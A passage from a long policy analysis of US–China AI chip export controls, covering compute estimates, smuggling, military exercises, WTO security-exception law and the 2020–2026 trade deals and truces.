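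China accused the United States of "economic coercion", according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), but it kept the truce and extended its pause on the mineral ban. Apart from the two measures of early 2025, this was the first time since 2022 that China had not quickly responded to a broad American chip rule by restricting minerals.

### How much compute the controls kept from China

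Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million (with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about 14% of a world total of 20 million. Epoch AI puts China's share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The two estimates differ mostly because Epoch AI counts only chips that Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled ones.

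The H200 orders give a rough idea of what China lacks. An H200 has the same processing performance as an H100, so 2 million of them would have increased ChinaTalk's estimate by about 70% in one year. Buyers often order more than they expect to receive, and Chinese regulators would have blocked some of the purchases, so the real effect of American licensing is probably smaller, though it would still be large.

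Smuggling makes up for part of the shortage. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and news investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Customs records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

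AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm counted more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips in China. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, this is equivalent to roughly a million H100s. That is within Epoch AI's range, although the count is from a later date and newer chips do more work with the same power.

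Prosecutors have caught some of the smuggling, usually long afterwards. In August 2025 they charged two people in California with shipping Nvidia chips through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. On 1 October 2026 they arrested the owner of a California server business over exports allegedly worth more than $300 million. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that report their location, describes both cases. It also cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025, so even the larger case was a small part of the trade.

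Renting chips overseas now matters more than smuggling them. The Straits Times cites an IFP forecast, made before the November rule, that Chinese companies would get nearly a third of their advanced compute from overseas data centres and 7% from smuggled chips by the end of 2027. A rule on rented chips therefore affects several times as much compute as an end to smuggling would, and it is easier to enforce because data centres are harder to move than chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled in roughly the first two weeks of the rule. Chinese companies may respond by training models in China and running them abroad.

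Chinese developers were short of compute even before the rule could have had much effect. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November DeepSeek introduced daily limits for free users and cut off long conversations. Existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence, so the older controls and growing demand are the likelier causes. American companies also limit free users, so DeepSeek's limits alone are weak evidence of a shortage.

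The machine controls had other gaps. The most advanced lithography machines have been off limits to China since 2019, but Dutch sales of the next-best kind to China doubled in 2023 and again in 2024, according to Esposito and Sergi. Chinese chipmakers were buying these machines while they still could. Dutch and Japanese companies also still service machines already in Chinese factories.

### Two readings of the same figures

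Critics see the growth of Chinese chipmaking as proof that the controls backfired. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, although the American rules were meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres. SMIC has since reportedly made 5-nanometre chips. ITIF argues that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to replace American suppliers and a protected market in which to do it.

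Supporters of the controls reply that making a working chip doesn't prove China can mass-produce such chips economically. SMIC makes its 5-nanometre chips at high cost and has to discard many of them. Huawei's total output, measured in computing power, is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. Both sides' evidence is sound, and together it shows that the controls have done little to stop China from designing good AI chips but much more to stop it from making them in quantity.

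The history of Chinese subsidies supports the critics less than they suggest. China's national chip funds raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, five years before the United States blacklisted Huawei, then 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The historian Chris Miller, whom ITIF quotes, estimates that Chinese governments at all levels have probably matched the spending in the American CHIPS Act nearly every year since 2014. The 70% target for domestic chips also predates the controls, although ITIF now gives the deadline as the end of the decade instead of 2025.

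The two sides also disagree about lost sales. Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion after the H20 ban, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. ITIF argues that American firms need this money for research. That argument seems weaker when chips are scarce, because a company that can sell everything it makes elsewhere loses little by losing China. The H200 rule suggests that chips are scarce, since it requires exporters to show that sales to China will not delay American orders. Nvidia did lose money on the H20, however, because it had designed the chip for Chinese buyers and could not easily resell it.

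Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) allows a direct comparison of the two readings. It projects how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese companies in 2030, under two American policies and two outcomes for Chinese chip production.

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Sells and rents chips to China under supervision | 5 times | 3 times |
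| Enforces strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy has no influence on Chinese production, strict controls give the United States a larger lead in both columns. The critics believe that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly. If they are right, the fair comparison is between strict controls with fast growth and supervised sales with slow growth. Both give a fivefold lead in 2030, so strict controls would not have increased the US lead by then. The lead in 2027 would still be larger under strict controls, at 12 times rather than seven.

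The H200 episode is the best available test of the critics' claim. The United States allowed H200 sales to China in January 2026, but the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying the chips. This suggests that China will support its own chipmakers whatever the United States does, which favours supporters of the controls. But the United States had earlier banned the H20 and then allowed its sale for a fee, which gave China good reason not to rely on American chips. Its reluctance may therefore be a result of earlier controls.

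The value of the larger lead depends on how quickly AI changes. Rhodium Group describes a camp, including Anthropic, that expects AI to begin building its own successors soon and wants to keep China behind during that period. Huang's side expects gradual change and would rather keep China dependent on American compute. Whether the bargaining model predicts a preventive war also depends on whether AI advances in one large jump or many small steps. People who expect a large jump see the most value in controls, but they also have the most reason to worry about how China will react to them.

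So far, the controls have clearly affected how much compute China has, but their effect on the quality of its models is much less certain. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that the controls made Chinese AI development costlier and less certain, but also credits Chinese developers with adapting to the compute shortage.

### Have trade restrictions led to military moves?

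The 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls raise the risk of war over Taiwan. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to reaching AGI with Taiwanese chips, they might act against the island when they otherwise would not. The essay gives no case in which a chip rule has led to military action.

China's large military exercises around Taiwan are the most visible events to compare with the chip rules. The table lists eight exercises and deployments from August 2022 to December 2025.

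| Exercise or deployment | What had just happened | Last major tightening of US technology controls |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Two months before the October controls |
| April 2023 | Taiwan's president meets the US House Speaker | 6 months earlier |
| August 2023 | Taiwan's vice-president passes through the US | 10 months earlier |
| May 2024 | Taiwan's new president takes office | 7 months earlier |
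| October 2024 | The president gives a National Day speech | 12 months earlier |
| December 2024 | The president stops in Hawaii and Guam | 1 week earlier |
| April 2025 | The president calls China a hostile foreign force | 11 weeks earlier |
| December 2025 | The US announces about $11 billion of arms for Taiwan | 3 months earlier |

Each of these had a political trigger involving Taiwan itself. Only the December 2024 deployment came within a month of a major new control, and Taiwan's president was travelling through American territory at the time. The December 2025 exercise came three weeks after the United States loosened its rules by approving the H200.

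The United States made six major changes to tighten its controls in this period: October 2022, October 2023, December 2024, and January, April and September 2025. One exercise began in the month after one of these measures, which is about what chance would produce. There were eight exercises in 41 months, and at that rate one would begin within 30 days after a randomly chosen date about 18% of the time, or about once for every six dates. Smaller additions to the Entity List are so frequent that one precedes almost any event, so they aren't evidence either way.

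With so few cases, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. Even if chip rules doubled the chance of an exercise in the following month, we would expect only about two exercises in those months. The comparison is evidence against a strong and immediate link, in which China regularly responds to chip rules by sending out ships and aircraft. China could respond more easily by restricting mineral exports, which it could do within a day and reverse in exchange for concessions.

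The influence of security disputes on trade is easier to see. After Pelosi visited Taiwan, China restricted imports of Taiwanese food. The official reason for the 2022 controls was concern about weapons design. CNAS researchers cited by CSIS later found that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory had still been getting restricted chips. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which, according to the company, Chinese state-backed hackers used its AI agent against about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski treat this campaign and the June 2026 order as parts of the same problem but do not show that one caused the other.

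China's ban on mineral exports to American military users has affected the armed forces more directly than any other trade measure, by making some weapons parts harder to obtain. A country that expected a war would have good reason to impose such a ban, so the American armed forces could take it as a warning as well as a penalty. China has suspended only part of its restrictions under the truce, and the Pentagon has an incentive to find other suppliers in any case.

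Domestic pressure may have helped keep the dispute economic. Bradford, Li and Waxman argue in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that businesses and domestic politics slow escalation in both countries. Nvidia's influence over the H20 and H200 decisions fits this argument, as does China's wish for stable relations before its 2027 leadership congress. But the same forces can also speed escalation. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill against rented compute, and the scandal of November 2026 weakened Nvidia just as officials were deciding on the new rule.

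None of this tests the slower danger in Copeland's theory. Leaders who gradually lose hope of buying chips would not necessarily hold a military exercise the week after a new rule, and Chinese companies have so far always had other ways to get compute. If the United States enforces it, the November 2026 rule closes off more of those ways than any earlier rule.

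## What trade law permits: treaties, the security exception and rulings

Most of the restrictions that the United States and China have placed on chips and minerals since 2018 would break WTO rules unless an exception covers them. The main rules are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that the WTO now administers. Article XI of *GATT 1947* (1947) lets a member tax its exports but forbids it to restrict them through quotas, licences "or other measures". This ban covers an American licence requirement for Nvidia's H200 chip and a Chinese one for gallium. Article I, the "most-favoured-nation" rule, requires a member to give every other member any advantage that it gives to one country. An export control that singles out one country therefore usually breaks both articles.

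WTO rules have already led China to drop one set of export restrictions. In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the WTO about Chinese export quotas and duties on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. The GATT allows export duties, but China had promised to give up most of its own when it joined the WTO in 2001. China argued that it was conserving a scarce resource, lost the case in 2014 and dropped the quotas and duties the next year. When it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, it instead cited national security, which the GATT treats differently from conservation.

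### The conditions of the security exception

Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint the security exception, Article XXI, together with the main ruling on it. The exception lets a member withhold any information whose release it considers harmful to its essential security interests. It also lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, in three circumstances:

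- The action relates to fissionable materials, from which countries make nuclear weapons and fuel.
- The action relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods that goes on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
- The member takes the action "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Governments disagree about how much of the security exception the words "which it considers" cover. The United States applies them to the whole clause, including the list of circumstances. IELP Blog's *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) explains that the United States told the panel in the steel case that the exception was self-judging and that no panel could rule on its use. On that reading, a government that invoked the exception would automatically win. On the narrower reading, a government decides for itself whether an action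 is necessary, but a panel can check whether one of the three circumstances exists.

The negotiating history favours the narrower reading. The United States proposed the text, and in July 1947 its delegate said that an exception for all measures relating to a member's security would "permit anything under the sun". The delegate also worried that countries would use security as a cover for measures with a commercial purpose, as the United States and China now suspect each other of doing.

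### How panels have applied it

No panel interpreted the exception until 2019, when one ruled on a complaint that Ukraine had brought in 2016 against Russian limits on the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review the matter. The United States, which took part as a third party, agreed that the panel could not rule on it. The panel disagreed with both and said that the exception was no "incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". It then went through four steps:

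1. The panel decides whether a war or emergency existed and whether the government acted while it lasted.
2. The government explains which essential interests it was protecting. It has to be more specific the further the situation is from armed conflict.
3. The panel asks whether the measure could plausibly protect those interests.
4. If so, the government alone decides whether the measure was necessary.

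Russia won because the UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as an armed conflict and the restrictions were plausibly related to the border. The panel described an emergency fairly broadly, as anything from armed conflict to "heightened tension or crisis". But it said political or economic differences count only if they give rise to military or public order interests.

| Ruling | What the government had done | Emergency? | Did the exception apply? |
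|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2019 | Restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods | Yes, armed conflict | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Kept a Qatari broadcaster from using Saudi lawyers; did not prosecute a pirate channel | Yes, broken relations with Qatar | Only to the first measure |
| United States, 2022 | Imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium | No | No |
| United States, 2022 | Made Hong Kong goods carry the label "China" | No | No |

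The Saudi ruling shows that an emergency does not excuse everything a government does during it. Saudi Arabia could plausibly say that cutting off contact with Qataris protected its security, but letting a pirate channel broadcast to Saudis had nothing to do with that aim.

In the steel case, the United States pointed to a worldwide glut of steel. In a report published in December 2022 (WTO, 2022), the panel did not find that this amounted to an emergency and recommended that the United States bring its tariffs into line with the GATT. According to 小林, in *米国－通商拡大法232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, the panel required a situation at least comparable to war in gravity. This test is stricter than "heightened tension", and the panel reached it without expressly relying on the earlier rulings.

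The panel in the Hong Kong case was just as strict. Its report, which the WTO released the same month, puts the burden of proof on the government that invokes the exception. *United States—Origin Marking Requirement* (Chaisse and Olaoye, 2023) explains why the United States did not meet it. The United States was worried about human rights in Hong Kong, but it still had diplomatic and economic relations with both Hong Kong and China, and its measures covered only certain areas. Chaisse and Olaoye doubt that stronger evidence would have changed the outcome.

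### A chip control under the exception

Nobody knows how a panel would treat a chip control, partly because governments have so far relied only on the emergency clause, as *The National Security Exception at the WTO* points out. The clause on military supply fits chips much better, and no panel has applied it. The arguments would probably go something like this:

| Condition | The American case | The Chinese answer |
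|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials | Chinese weapons laboratories use restricted chips | A chip is not a nuclear material |
| Military supply | Any Chinese company may have to serve the armed forces, so civilian sales supply them indirectly | Most buyers run online shops and chatbots, and the controls cover them too |
| War or emergency | China rehearses blockades of Taiwan | The two governments trade heavily, hold summits and have a truce |
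| Plausible link to security | AI chips improve weapons and military planning | The US government lets companies sell the chips if it gets a share |

The United States would probably lose under the nuclear materials clause. It would very likely lose under the emergency clause too if a panel used either of the 2022 tests, since its relations with China are far from a breakdown. Under the 2019 wording it would have a chance, because repeated military exercises around Taiwan could count as heightened tension. The truce helps both economies but weakens this argument, because a government that has just promised a year of calmer trade would struggle to show that there is an emergency.

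Military supply is the best American argument. The 2019 panel said that "relating to" requires a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means". A ban on sales to a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons would easily meet this test. A performance limit that applies to every buyer in China is harder to defend, and would depend on a panel accepting that American officials cannot tell civilian buyers from military ones. Narrow exemptions, such as the one for online shops' recommendation systems in the November 2026 rule, would help the American case because they suggest that the United States tried to spare trade with no military use.

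The chip sales since 2025 make the plausibility test harder for the United States to meet. The 2019 panel's example of bad faith was relabelling trade interests as security interests. As evidence of this, China could cite the 15% share of revenue that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, the 25% tariff on the H200, and the American offer of chips in return for minerals. But the test requires only a plausible argument, and the United States could plausibly reply that limited sales of older chips weaken Huawei while keeping the best chips out of China.

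China's ban on exporting dual-use minerals to American military users fits the military supply clause almost word for word, but its ban on all gallium exports to the United States would be much harder to justify, because gallium also goes into ordinary telecommunications equipment. A ruling against the American chip controls would therefore give the United States a good argument against several of China's controls.

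A panel could test the motives behind a trade measure better than a rival government can, because it can ask for an explanation and check whether the measure matches it. However, the real reasons for a chip control may lie in classified intelligence, which the security exception lets a government withhold.

### China's complaint against the chip controls

China began a WTO case, DS615, on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings came out. It accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far, according to *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022). China's claims include breaches of Articles I and XI of the GATT and of the WTO agreements on services, investment and intellectual property, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and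 Related Services and Technologies*.

DS615 has not moved past consultations, the first stage of a WTO complaint. If consultations fail, the complaining country can ask for a panel. The WTO listed the case as in consultations at the end of 2022, and in January 2026 USTR's case page still listed it as pending and showed no panel. Taiwan asked to join the consultations because its companies earned 26% of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021. In its reply, USTR repeated the American position that national security is not a matter for WTO review.

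China has not explained publicly why it stopped there, but it has little to gain from continuing, because the United States would ignore a defeat. To win, China would also have to argue for a narrow security exception while its own mineral controls depend on a broad one. As a third party in the Russian case, it accepted that panels may review security claims but urged "extreme caution", a position that would suit it whether it later brought such a case or defended one.

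A panel would also be slow. China's steel complaint took about 56 months, from April 2018 to December 2022. At that pace, a panel on the October 2022 chip rule would report around August 2027, long after the United States had replaced the thresholds in that rule. WTO remedies apply only to the future, so the United States would owe nothing for the years before the ruling.

### Why a ruling cannot become final

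A panel's report takes effect when the WTO's members adopt it. Adoption is almost automatic, since members can block it only if all of them, including the winner, object. But the losing side may appeal first, and the members cannot adopt the report until the appeal is over.

Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. The WTO appoints them by consensus, so one country can block every appointment. The United States has done so since 2017. The body fell below three members in December 2019 and now has none, so it cannot hear appeals. If the losing country appeals, the ruling does not become final, and the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

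On 24 November 2026, 132 WTO members proposed filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body, and the United States refused for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States says the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It complained in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that nobody had dealt with its concerns. The other members reply that the body should keep working while they discuss reform. Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration also kept the block in place, so a change of president may not end it.

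The United States uses the gap to stall rulings against it. It appealed the steel rulings, which puts them on hold indefinitely, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. It also appealed the Hong Kong ruling and said it would keep the labels, according to Semafor's *The US can't say Hong Kong products are 'made in China'*. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body and, at the same meeting, appealed a ruling on its clean energy tax credits.

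A working Appellate Body would not have settled the chip dispute either. In its response to the steel rulings, USTR (2022) denied that the WTO had any authority to second-guess a member on security. At most, China could win permission to raise its own trade barriers, and it already retaliates without permission. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* describes an August 2023 ruling that China's retaliation for the steel tariffs itself broke WTO rules. A final ruling would, however, cap retaliation, which neither country's current practice does.

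Some WTO members have set up a partial substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which they agree to take appeals to arbitrators. China, the European Union and Japan take part, but the United States does not. China therefore cannot get a final ruling against the American chip controls, but it could get one against the controls that the Netherlands and Japan placed on chipmaking machines at the United States' request.

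### The agreements that made chips tariff-free

Trade treaties helped the AI supply chain much more before it became a security issue. In the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, 29 governments promised to abolish tariffs on computers, semiconductors, telecommunications equipment and many of the machines for making chips. The agreement now has more than 80 members, including China, which joined in 2003. Members charge no tariff on these goods from any WTO member, so exporters in WTO countries outside the agreement benefit too. World exports of the products it covers roughly tripled from $549 billion in 1996 to $1.7 trillion in 2015. Much of that growth would have happened anyway because demand for computers and phones soared, but without the agreement, a chip that crosses several borders before it reaches a data centre would have faced a tariff at many of them.

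The 1996 list of products soon fell behind the technology, and some countries charged tariffs of as much as 25% on newer kinds of chip that it did not mention. In 2015 more than 50 WTO members, including the United States and China, agreed to phase out tariffs on another 201 products, which accounted for about $1.3 trillion in trade a year. WITA's *International Cooperation in the Semiconductor Sector* (2022) credits the World Semiconductor Council, an industry body that includes Chinese companies, with pressing for the newer chips to be included.

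The agreement has a large gap for AI because it covers tariffs but not export controls, which fall under Article XI and its exceptions. A zero tariff on the best AI chips does not help a Chinese company that export controls prevent from buying them.

Even the tariff promises are now being broken. The 50% American tariff on Chinese semiconductors plainly violates a promise to charge no tariff. The United States imposed it under the same statute as the tariffs that a WTO panel ruled against in 2020, a ruling it also appealed. AFP's *WTO faults US over Trump's China tariffs* (2020) put the Chinese goods affected by those earlier tariffs at about $250 billion. The 25% tariff on the H200 was imposed under the same law as the steel tariffs, so the United States would probably have to defend it with the security argument that failed in 2022.

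### Rules on data, source code and rented compute

AI companies also need to move data across borders and sell software abroad without handing over their secrets. Newer trade agreements cover both in their digital trade chapters. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, lets companies transfer data across borders for business. It also bars governments from demanding "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software", or the algorithms in that code, as a condition of allowing its sale. Regulators and courts can still demand access for a specific investigation.

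These rules protect AI companies from one kind of protectionism, being forced to reveal their technology to enter a foreign market. They could also hinder a regulator that wanted to inspect every powerful model before release, since that is not a specific investigation. It is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, count as source code.

None of this binds the United States and China in their dealings with each other. China belongs to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), an Asian agreement that has no source code rule. RCEP protects data flows, but members may restrict them for essential security reasons, and such measures "shall not be disputed by other Parties". The USMCA's general security exception is nearly as wide. It keeps the GATT's words "it considers necessary" but drops the list of circumstances in which the exception applies, so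 a panel has almost nothing to check. Both countries have therefore accepted, in their newer agreements, the self-judging exception that WTO panels refused to read into the GATT.

American support for digital trade rules has also faded. In October 2023 the United States stopped backing proposals at the WTO on data flows and source code, saying it wanted room to regulate technology companies. Since 1998, WTO members had promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads. That promise has lapsed, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that members failed to revive it at their October 2026 meeting.

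Renting out a data centre is a service, and the WTO's services agreement has no general ban on export restrictions like the one for goods in Article XI. Restricting Chinese customers' remote access to American chips is therefore probably easier to defend than restricting shipments. But the November 2026 rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Those chips are goods, so these countries could complain under Article XI, and the United States would find it hard to claim an emergency in its relations with Singapore.

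### Agreements that spread restrictions

An economic treaty can also add restrictions, as an early agreement on chips shows. In the 1980s American chipmakers accused Japanese companies of selling memory chips below cost and of keeping foreign chips out of Japan. In a September 1986 agreement, Japan promised to monitor its companies' costs and export prices, including for sales to third countries, and to help foreign chipmakers sell more in Japan. A confidential side letter mentioned a foreign market share of about 20% within five years. In April 1987 the United States decided that Japan was not complying and put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese electronics.

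The foreign share of Japan's chip market rose from roughly a tenth in 1986 to more than 20% at the end of 1992. But the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war* attributes the American chip industry's recovery to innovation and the collapse of Japan's bubble economy rather than to the trade agreements. Memory chip prices rose, which hurt American computer makers and helped South Korean chipmakers grow.

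European buyers paid the higher prices even though the European Community had not signed the agreement, so the Community complained under the GATT. In 1988 a panel found that Japan's monitoring of exports to third countries broke Article XI, even though it worked mostly through informal pressure on companies. Under the panel's reasoning, which still applies, a country that restricts exports because the United States wants it to is responsible for the restriction. Informal pressure can also count as a restriction, which would make it harder for China to deny responsibility for discouraging purchases of the H200.

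Recent American trade deals follow the same method with different aims, using access to the American market to obtain a partner's cooperation against China:

- The European Union agreed in August 2025 to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt American security standards to "avoid technology leakage to destinations of concern", as Bermingham (2025), in *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*, reports. The text does not name China.
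- Britain agreed in May 2025 to work to meet American requirements on the security of its steel, aluminium and drug supply chains and on "the nature of ownership" of factories, according to Asia Times (2025).
- Malaysia's agreement of October 2025, which ties it to American export controls, also commits it to stop its companies from undermining them and provides for it to match certain American import restrictions on other countries.
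- Under Taiwan's deal of January 2026, Taiwanese companies pledged $250 billion of investment in the United States, and those that build chip factories there can import a quota of chips without the new American tariffs.

China objected to the British terms, saying that cooperation between two countries should not harm a third. Zhang Yansheng, a Chinese economist cited by Asia Times, called such "poison pill" terms worse than the tariffs. An earlier, stronger version in the USMCA lets the other members leave on six months' notice if one signs a free trade agreement with a "non-market" country, which in practice means China.

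These deals have legal problems of their own. Britain got a 10% tariff on 100,000 cars a year, a lower rate than most other countries get. The most-favoured-nation rule allows such preferences mainly within free trade agreements that cover substantially all trade, and these deals cover far less. In the steel case, the WTO panel found that exempting Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea from the tariffs broke this rule. The deals also depend on the threat of higher American tariffs, which exceed the limits the United States accepted in the WTO. A partner that makes such a deal accepts an American restriction in exchange for partial relief from an unlawful tariff.

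Supply chain pacts between the United States and its partners demand less. The Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement, in force since February 2024, has 14 signatories, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Malaysia. Members warn one another about shortages and coordinate in a crisis, but the agreement does not cut tariffs or commit them to keep exports flowing. The Pax Silica declaration of December 2025 brought the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and others together to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. It is a political statement that no court can enforce. The two pacts help members depend less on China, but they do not stop any member, including the United States, from cutting off supplies to another.

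### Where trade law still has some force

Trade law has had almost no effect on the chip controls themselves. No panel has examined them, the United States rejects any ruling on security, and China uses its control over mineral supplies, rather than lawsuits, as leverage in negotiations. The main effect has been that officials in both governments take care to cite national security when they describe their measures. That may do some harm, because a government that has called a restriction vital to its security will find it embarrassing to give it up in negotiations.

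Trade law has more force over tariffs and subsidies, as long as the losing country does not appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members. In 2004 the United States complained that China was using its tax system to favour its own chipmakers. The two countries settled within four months, according to International Tax Review's *US and China negotiate end to semiconductor row*. WTO rules still forbid subsidies that require recipients to use domestic goods instead of imported ones. A government may therefore pay for a chip factory, but not on condition that the factory buys only domestic machines. China used these rules to win a case against the American clean energy tax credits, and only an American appeal has kept the ruling from becoming final.

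China also continues to use the WTO's dispute system against countries other than the United States. Kanth's *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (2026) reports that China obtained a panel in June on India's tariffs on information technology products and its solar subsidies. The next month, another panel found that Türkiye's extra tariffs and import licences for Chinese electric vehicles broke the rules, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes WTO ruling against Türkiye's vehicle restrictions* (2026). Türkiye has not yet had to comply because the two countries have repeatedly asked for more time, putting off the ruling's adoption until at least 17 December. This suggests that they are using the ruling as a starting point for a deal.

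Malaysia or Singapore could not win a tariff fight with the United States or China, but a WTO ruling would give either a respectable reason to refuse a demand and some support from other members. This may be the most useful role left for trade law in AI. Trade β Blog's *Why a stronger WTO is needed for a stable and prosperous world* (2026) warns that if the WTO fades and trade splits into many small agreements, uncertainty and costs will rise for everyone. In Copeland's terms, that uncertainty means lower trade expectations.

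Any effect on the risk of war is harder to find. Martin and colleagues found no clear difference between WTO members and other countries in military disputes, and their data come mostly from years when the system worked better than it does now. A legal promise of supply could reassure Chinese leaders only if they believed the United States would keep it in a crisis over Taiwan, but the security exception would be easiest to invoke then.

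## The record of US–China trade deals and truces, 2020–2026

The United States and China have bargained directly because neither expects the WTO to settle their disputes. Most of their deals since 2020 exchange lower American tariffs for Chinese purchases and, since 2025, Chinese minerals. Advanced AI chips hardly appear in these deals.

### Phase One, 2020–2021

The United States and China signed the "Phase One" agreement in January 2020, after almost two years of rising tariffs. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over the next two years than it would have bought at 2017 levels. The extra purchases were to be about $78 billion of manufactured goods, $52 billion of energy, $38 billion of services and $32 billion of farm products. China also promised to stop pressing foreign companies to hand over technology. In return, the United States halved a 15% tariff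 on about $120 billion of Chinese goods and cancelled another planned tariff, but it kept 25% tariffs on about $250 billion of other Chinese goods.

Chad Bown, an American trade economist, calculated that China bought about $290 billion, or 58%, of the $502 billion it had promised. Two years of purchases at the 2017 level would have totalled $302 billion, so China bought none of the extra $200 billion. Farm products came closest to their target, at 83%, while energy reached only 37%. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, because Chinese tourists and students could not travel to the United States. But the targets were also implausible, since the one for 2021 was more than 80% above what China had bought in 2017.

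On paper, Phase One had the strongest enforcement of all these agreements. A government with a complaint took it to successively higher officials. If they could not settle it, that government could raise tariffs in proportion to the harm, and the other had promised not to retaliate. If the other government thought the tariffs were imposed in bad faith, its only recourse was to leave the agreement on 60 days' notice. No outsider judged disputes. The United States never imposed such tariffs over China's missed purchases, perhaps because they would have hurt American importers and ended the deal. It did not open a formal investigation of China's compliance until October 2025, days before it made the next purchase agreement.

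Phase One did not cover export controls or China's industrial subsidies. Four months after signing it, the United States stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips.

### The truce of 2025

In spring 2025 the two governments raised tariffs on each other until the American rate reached 145% and the Chinese rate 125%. In May they met in Geneva and suspended most of the increases for 90 days. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025), the meeting produced their first joint statement on trade in many years. The United States soon accused China of withholding rare earths it had agreed to release, and blocked sales of chip design software to China until July.

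In August the United States extended its tariff suspension to 10 November (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Suspension of the Heightened Tariffs*, 2025). During the extension, the United States issued the affiliates rule, and China responded with its worldwide rare earth rules. The early truce held down tariffs but did not prevent new export controls.

Trump and Xi agreed on a wider deal in Busan, South Korea, in late October. The terms below come from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

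| | China's promises | American promises |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Suspend the retaliatory tariffs announced since March 2025 | Cut the tariffs imposed over fentanyl by 10 percentage points; keep other increases suspended |
| Export controls | Suspend the October 2025 rare earth rules; issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Suspend the affiliates rule |
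| Purchases | 12 million tonnes of soybeans in the last two months of 2025, then 25 million a year through 2028 | None |
| Chip companies | End investigations of American chip companies; let the Chinese factories of the chipmaker Nexperia resume exports | None |
| Shipping | Lift sanctions on shipping companies | Suspend measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding |

China also promised to restrict exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The White House listed no procedure for complaints.

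China has kept its promise on soybeans better than its promise on minerals. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that China was on course to buy its 25 million tonnes of soybeans. That is roughly as much as it bought in 2024, before the tariff fight, so the deal only restored earlier trade. The White House said in 2025 that the general licences for minerals would amount to the "de facto removal" of controls dating back to 2023. But it sought relief from rare earth shortages again at both its May and September 2026 summits with China, which suggests that China had not removed the controls in practice.

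### How a shared deadline works

Most of the main measures that the two governments suspended in Busan can now return on the same day.

| Suspended measure | Whose measure | First deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tariffs on Chinese goods | United States | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Affiliates rule | United States | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Worldwide rare earth rules | China | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
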